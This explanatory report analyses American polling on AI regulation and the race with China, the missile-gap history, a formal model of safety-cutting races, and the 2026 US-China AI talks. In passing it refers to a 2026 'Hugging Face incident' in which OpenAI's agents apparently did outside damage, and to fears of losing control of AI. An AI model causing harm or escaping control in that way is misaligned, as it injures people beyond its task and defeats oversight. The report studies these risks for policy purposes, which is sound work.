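RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that 72% of respondents rated the importance of U.S. world leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% gave it a 10. RAND concluded that the public seemed to agree that "winning that race should be a top national priority", but it had not asked respondents to weigh AI against other priorities or to give anything up for it.

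The following year the same researchers published the rest of the results. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, reported that 78% had given a 6 or higher to having a responsible body monitor the most capable AI systems for safety, and 48% had given it a 10. Since 72% and 78% add up to 150%, at least half of the respondents must have rated both goals that highly. A politician could quote either article truthfully and leave out half of what these people wanted. (RAND paid for the survey from its own income and from philanthropic gifts.)

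Gallup found the same combination, with 80% saying they would keep safety rules and 79% saying it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The AI Policy Institute's respondents had preferred safety reviews to helping companies move quickly. By 71% to 17%, they also chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's "strategic advantage" over giving developers freedom to innovate. Many people evidently don't equate beating rivals with leaving AI companies alone.

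It is coherent to want both AI leadership and regulation. A government can restrict chip exports, make companies guard their models against theft and test those models before release. Of the same voters, 64% supported limits on sharing AI technology with China, Russia and other adversaries. The two goals conflict only if safety rules slow developers enough to lose the lead. Pollsters who ask about leadership and regulation separately don't make people consider that possibility, while those who force a choice between the two assume that it is true.

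Pollsters can also make the public's wish to lead in AI look stronger or weaker by choosing which answers to count as support. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported in July that 43% of adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. That is far below RAND's 72%, but adding the 34% who called it somewhat important brings Pew's total to 77%. Adults under 30 were the least likely to call American leadership extremely or very important, at 26%, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over.

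Pew found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI than the United States, 12% thought the United States was more advanced, 18% called them equal and 33% were not sure. The available evidence on models and chips suggests that the United States is ahead. The public has thus accepted an exaggerated version of the warning about China without concluding that safety rules must go. If people learned that their country was ahead, they would have even less reason to give up safeguards.

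Rivalry with China seems to reduce support for international agreements more than support for domestic rules. When the AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards with other countries, and included the objection that China might continue without restrictions, 55% were in favour and 26% against, one of the lowest levels of support for any safety measure in the survey. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported that voters preferred protecting the public to promoting innovation by 80% to 19%, but split 51% to 49% on whether to coordinate regulation with other countries or act alone. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI.

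Other results show more support for cooperation. Gallup found that 42% of respondents wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad group of friendly countries, and 14% wanted it to work alone. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that 43% of Americans expected AI to harm relations with China and 5% expected it to help.

The Chinese public also appears to want AI regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that support for regulating AI was strongest in China, Britain and the United States. People in an authoritarian state may hesitate to tell a stranger that they oppose regulation, so the Chinese result may overstate support. Political ideology made no difference to people's answers across the seven countries.

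### Extinction, jobs and children

Campaigners for AI regulation have tested whether fear of extinction moves people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four randomly chosen messages at a time, 15 times, and picked the most and least compelling. Having to choose stopped people from calling every message important, as they could have done with ratings.

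Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and came only fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, who were more receptive to them than most. Trippenbach and colleagues believe that AI could cause extinction and want the public to demand action, so they had no reason to play down the danger.

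They suggested that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be and struggle to relate to dangers nobody has experienced. The test did not check these explanations, though they are plausible. It also measured only how compelling people found one message compared with another. Participants did not have to sign a petition or call a legislator, and a message that ranks last might still persuade some people. The test predates the alarming events of 2026, including the Hugging Face incident and Jacob Coxon's resignation, which may have made loss of control easier to imagine.

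The result does not necessarily conflict with the AI Policy Institute's finding that 84% of voters agreed that losing control of AI was a serious risk and that Congress should ensure somebody addressed it. The institute's question gave no opposing argument, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. People can also think a danger is real and still worry more about their jobs.

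These results make the distraction hypothesis less likely for the public. If people find extinction less compelling than jobs or children, talking about it is unlikely to distract them from those concerns. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The marketing explanation has a similar problem, unless the companies' warnings are aimed at investors and officials instead of the public.

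### Majorities without a federal law

The AI Policy Institute began its survey eight days after Trump signed his June order on voluntary reviews. In the survey, 65% of respondents wanted mandatory reviews and 22% preferred voluntary ones. Congress had repeatedly considered barring states from regulating AI, but only 16% of respondents supported doing so. Half wanted to let states regulate AI until Congress acted, and another 20% wanted to let states set their own rules regardless.

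Polls have found majorities for caution since at least 2024, so Congress's failure to act is not simply a slow response to a sudden change in public opinion. Some states have passed safety laws, so public opinion may count for more there. In Washington, one likely obstacle is that voters care more about other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, including the United States, in which respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A member of Congress can ignore a 70% majority if hardly any of those people will change their vote over AI.

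Voters also disagree about who should write the rules. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. Any bill must give the job to somebody, so it may lose the support of people who preferred someone else.

Republican members of Congress also answer first to their party's primary voters. If those voters resemble the MAGA supporters whom POLITICO found evenly split, members have less reason to vote for strict rules than the national figures suggest. The industry's campaign money adds to the pressure against regulation. Still, the gap may not need an AI-specific explanation. Large majorities of Americans have favoured background checks on all gun sales for years, but Congress has not made them law.

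Polls can't show how much each of these obstacles matters, because people who tell a pollster that an issue is important may still vote on something else, such as the price of food. Interest groups often say that their issue will decide votes. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists' organisations, said this about AI and copyright. Jones (2026) reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that the coalition's poll found guardrails and copyright protection more popular than leading China in technology.

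These pollsters also did not question members of Congress. Some members may oppose AI rules because they believe the rules would help China, while others may find that argument useful for defending a position they already held. Public opinion surveys cannot show which is the case.

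## What race talk does to relations between the United States and China

China published its AI plan in July 2017, and by November two researchers at the University of Cambridge had written *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), which warned about the language of a race. The paper considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including developers cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. The narrative can do harm even if nobody is racing yet, because each government may speed up if it believes the other already has.

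Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that the race narrative encourages policymakers to see even the other country's precautions as offensive moves. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its rival feel less safe, so the rival responds in kind. AI makes the dilemma worse because the same equipment can be used for defence and attack. A government that builds data centres to find flaws in its own banks' software could also use them to hack another country's banks.

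Xiao adds that officials may mistake an AI accident for an attack. If OpenAI's agents had hit a Chinese power company in the Hugging Face incident, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether Washington was behind it. People who already believe the two countries are in a race are more likely to assume that it was.

Liu and Widder describe a similar loop in policy, in which officials use the race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race. For example, DeepSeek's success with chips that complied with American export controls became an argument for tighter controls. This doesn't show that the controls were a mistake, because a government with a sound military reason for restricting chips would also tighten a rule that wasn't working.

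Many critics say that the race narrative is self-fulfilling. CNAS (2019) published a summary of a Foreign Affairs article arguing that the perception of a race was more dangerous than falling behind. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports the same worry in a series of essays from a Cambridge project. Repeating the claim doesn't prove it, however, and an earlier contest in which Americans misjudged a rival provides better evidence.

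### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Soon afterwards the Soviet Union launched the first two Sputnik satellites. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviet Union had, or soon would have, far more ICBMs than the United States.

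In *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, Parkinson and Potter (1975) compared the forecasts that American intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of Soviet launchers that analysts later established.

| Date | Forecast by most agencies | Forecast by the Air Force | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 185 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250 to 350 | 385 | 38 |
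| Mid-1963 | 350 to 450 | 640 | 91 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, which analysts took as a sign that it meant to deploy many of them. Soviet leaders had actually decided to deploy only a few of these cumbersome missiles while they developed a better one. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also claimed in February 1959 that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and CIA officials accepted this as fact in a paper that June.

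By September 1961, new intelligence had led the agencies to cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, but the Air Force put the number at about 50. One of the four reasons its intelligence chief gave, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". But a weak country can also be hostile, and may bluster because it is weak. Americans make a similar mistake about AI if they treat China's ambitions as evidence that it is ahead.

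The Air Force stood to receive many of the new American missiles, so it had an interest in a high estimate. But Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in January 1961, said in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he thought its officers had misread the data without meaning to mislead anyone.

John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on the gap. Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, quotes him as saying that the country was "gambling with our survival". Within weeks of his taking office, McNamara told reporters that he saw no danger from a missile gap, according to Time's *Defense*. The build-up went ahead anyway:

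- In his first State of the Union message, Kennedy announced "prompt action to accelerate our entire missile program". The U.S. Naval Institute (1961) reported that the navy would get its submarine-launched Polaris missiles nine to ten months sooner.
- That spring he asked for ten more Polaris submarines, making 29 in all, and 150 more land-based Minuteman missiles, as Time reported.
- Later in 1961 the argument was about how many more to add. McNamara, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, recommended another 100 Minuteman missiles in protected silos and 50 mobile ones, while the Air Force wanted 600 in silos alone.

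Fear of a missile gap helped start a build-up that continued after the fear proved mistaken. But it wasn't the only cause. Polaris submarines could survive a surprise attack, which was a good reason to want them even if the Soviet Union had few missiles.

It is harder to show that the American build-up provoked a Soviet one. The Soviet force grew from 4 launchers in 1961 to 91 in 1963, but work on the newer missile had probably begun around 1958. The American agencies did expect the growing number of protected American silos to influence how many missiles the Soviet Union later built.

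The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) uses the missile gap as a warning about AI. It quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, who wrote that the 1961 estimate had found "exactly four" Soviet ICBMs, against about forty American ones. The estimate actually gave a different number, and analysts settled on four later, but Ellsberg was right that the United States was ahead.

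The article also covers the atomic bomb, which American scientists hurried to build because they feared that Nazi Germany would get one first. Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942, but the article concludes that the scientists were right to press ahead that year, given how little they knew. A government can't always wait until it is certain about its rival, so the best remedy is better intelligence and a willingness to slow down when the intelligence changes.

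Good intelligence is in some ways harder to get about AI than about missiles. Spy planes and satellites could photograph launch sites, but they can't photograph algorithms. The AI expert Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin, warns that a country could easily fake an advance and send its rivals chasing it. In other ways intelligence about AI is easier to get, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models and anyone can test them. American officials know more about Chinese AI today than their predecessors knew about Soviet missiles in 1959. The threat is also more real, since Chinese models are close behind American ones. The closest equivalent to the missile gap today is the belief that China is already ahead, which Pew found that 36% of Americans hold.

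### A model of hostility and risk

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a mathematical model to show how hostility between competitors can make a disaster more likely. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

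A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much each team minds the other winning. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake it:

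1. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It can then expect a payoff of about s − Δ.
2. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e).
3. It gains by overtaking only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. The table shows the resulting risk of disaster for two sizes of lead.

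| Enmity (e) | Risk with a lead of 0.2 | Risk with a lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 50% |

With a lead of 0.2, doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk of disaster from 60% to 80%, even though the technology and the teams' abilities stay the same. If hostile rhetoric makes each country mind the other's success more, the rhetoric alone can make a disaster more likely.

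The model also gives some support to Dario Amodei's case for chip controls, because a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful. But the controls may also increase enmity. Liu and Widder quote an article from the Chinese news agency Xinhua that described the American restrictions as an attempt to strangle China's industrial development. In the model, the risk depends on the lead divided by the enmity, so a policy that doubled both would leave the risk unchanged.

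Another result suggests that more openness between the two countries could increase the risk. In the model, teams take more risks when they know how capable everyone is, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk is 50% if nobody knows anyone's capability and 67% if everybody does. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust, and so to reach agreements that would end the race.

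Nobody can measure enmity between governments on a scale from 0 to 1, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model also relies on assumptions that may not hold for the United States and China:

- There is one winner. An article in Lawfare argues that an AI race has no finish line and that knowledge leaks to competitors. If the loser catches up soon afterwards, it has less reason to take risks to avoid losing.
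- A disaster is equally bad for every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. That is true of extinction. A smaller accident might mostly hurt the country that caused it, which would give its government a stronger reason to be careful.
- Every team knows how dangerous its choices are. A government that thinks AI is safe will neglect precautions even if it has no enemies.
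- The teams can't negotiate or attack each other, and governments can do both.

The model also treats enmity as an input, so it can't show that speeches increase enmity. American officials may fear a Chinese victory because China is a dictatorship, and Chinese officials may fear an American victory because the United States has already restricted China's access to chips. Some of that enmity would remain if everyone stopped talking about a race.

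Other models differ on whether fear of a catastrophe would restrain the competitors. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two players race no matter how large the catastrophe might be, because it would hit both equally and so cancels out when they compare racing with waiting. If that is right, making both governments more afraid of AI won't slow either down. But the conclusion is much weaker if one country's restraint makes the catastrophe less likely, because waiting then has a benefit that racing lacks.

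*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one country races, its rival becomes more likely to race too. The usual view leaves out this effect. It assumes that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does, so a rival will race regardless. If the paper is right, an American government deciding whether to speed up would have to count China's response as a reason not to.

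### When the country behind can attack

A country that is losing a race might attack its rival, as well as cut its own safety. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, point out that states have gone to war because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They see reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI: leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might not stop a rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

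*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a set of role-playing exercises in which participants act as governments and AI companies. The organisers frequently saw good safety work undone when a state that was behind started a conflict to stop its rival from dominating the world. Participants usually portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, and the AI companies as less responsible than either government. These are the organisers' impressions of what people imagined, so they are poor evidence of what Xi Jinping would do, though better evidence of how people reason once they accept that the winner of the race will rule everyone else.

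Sarah Kreps defends moving faster in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She argues that most of the danger comes from the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments are more likely to miscalculate, so a shorter wait would leave less time for mistakes. But it would also leave less time to set up ways of preventing them. And if AGI arrived in only one country, the other would know for certain that it was behind, which is when fighting tended to start in the role-playing exercises.

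### How China responds to American race talk

Samm Sacks, a researcher who is critical of the race narrative, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration released its *AI Action Plan*. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Sacks told the story to Transformer, and the participant is anonymous. One remark can't show how Chinese policy works, but this one is believable because opponents of AI rules in Washington similarly cite competition with China to argue against regulation.

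Xiao also argues that the race narrative makes it hard for politicians to propose cooperation without seeming to give up an advantage. When Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials".

Concern about AI safety persists in China despite American race talk. China still requires security assessments of generative AI, and the Communist Party's theory journal has published a warning about threats to human survival. At most, the evidence suggests that race talk makes the job harder for people like the participant in Shanghai.

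Chinese state media make the broader accusation that both American camps in the debate over slowing down AI want to contain China. Qi reported that view in the Global Times. Two days earlier, the newspaper had published *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), in which Xin Qiang of Fudan University in Shanghai said that Washington was paying more attention to containing China and that safety risked being pushed aside.

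The accusation is partly fair. Amodei wanted tighter chip controls and a slowdown that kept the democracies in front. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a plan to stay ahead, even if Amodei mainly wanted to prevent a disaster. Xiao describes this misreading, which Amodei's own terms encourage.

Other parts of the accusation are wrong. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that no company would slow down and that each just wanted the others to. But OpenAI had paused some of its training the month before, and Anthropic later announced its own delay.

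State media also have their own purposes. The Chinese government wants the United States to lift its chip controls and other countries to see China as the more cooperative power. Chen's article praises China's proposals on AI governance at the United Nations. Experts in both articles say China's rapid progress has made Americans nervous, but they blame the American response and don't criticise anything China has done.

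The articles that deplore the race also celebrate China's progress in it. Qi cites a Stanford report that the gap between the two countries' best models had shrunk to 2.7%. In Chen's article, Ma says the United States will not be able to hold back China's progress. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles helped convince Americans they were behind, and Chinese boasts about AI can have the same effect. The Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun blamed "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" for damaging AI governance, but the fear comes from both governments.

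### The talks of 2026

Talk of a race did not stop the United States and China from agreeing to work together on AI in September 2026. That month, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, and Donald Trump told reporters that whoever won AI would win. The agreement came after Xi arrived in Washington for a summit on 25 September. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue* (2026) reported that the United States announced regular talks with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Xiao had proposed something similar for incidents where nobody could be sure who was responsible.

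Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that commitment in a written statement after the talks (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

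An unwritten promise can still influence how armies behave, but it is easy to misunderstand. A human could be "involved" by choosing each target or by switching on a system that then chooses hundreds. If the two governments mean different things by "involved", either could later accuse the other of breaking its word, and the promise would have added to the mistrust.

Fear of the technology probably helped to bring about the talks. They followed a year of alarming events, including the release of Claude Mythos to selected organisations in April and the Hugging Face incident in the summer. Transformer reported that the two governments were already considering official talks in the spring, with Bessent leading the American side. Bessent had also called the urgent meeting with Wall Street about Mythos. Officials who feared accidents and runaway systems would also want an incident channel, which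 would do little to help either country win a race.

There are other explanations for the dialogue. Leaders like to have something to announce after a summit, and AI was an obvious subject. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024, well before the scares of 2026, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump called warnings about AI "a hoax" in the same month that his government agreed to the dialogue, so he may not have shared the fear.

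Rivalry can also be a reason to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline during the Cold War because each worried that the other might start a war by mistake. Countries that trust each other have less need for one. The 2026 talks are therefore not good evidence that the rivalry had eased.

These agreements count against the strongest version of the self-fulfilling account, in which belief in a race leaves no room for cooperation. They do not rule out a weaker version, in which that belief prevents only cooperation that would make a country fall behind, because nothing the two governments agreed on would do that. Neither government announced a limit on training more powerful models, which pacing would require. The race narrative is one possible reason. Another is that neither government could easily check whether the other was keeping to such a limit.

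Trump's race talk may have made the agreement easier for him. Few Americans would suspect a president of being soft on China after he had promised to beat it, whereas Sanders was accused of this for sharing a platform with two scientists. If so, the race narrative restricts some politicians more than others, and cooperation depends heavily on whether the most hawkish ones want it.

The incident channel will get its first serious test when an AI system in one country does damage in the other and the first country's officials say it was an accident. What both governments have been telling their own people about the race will affect whether the other country's officials believe them.
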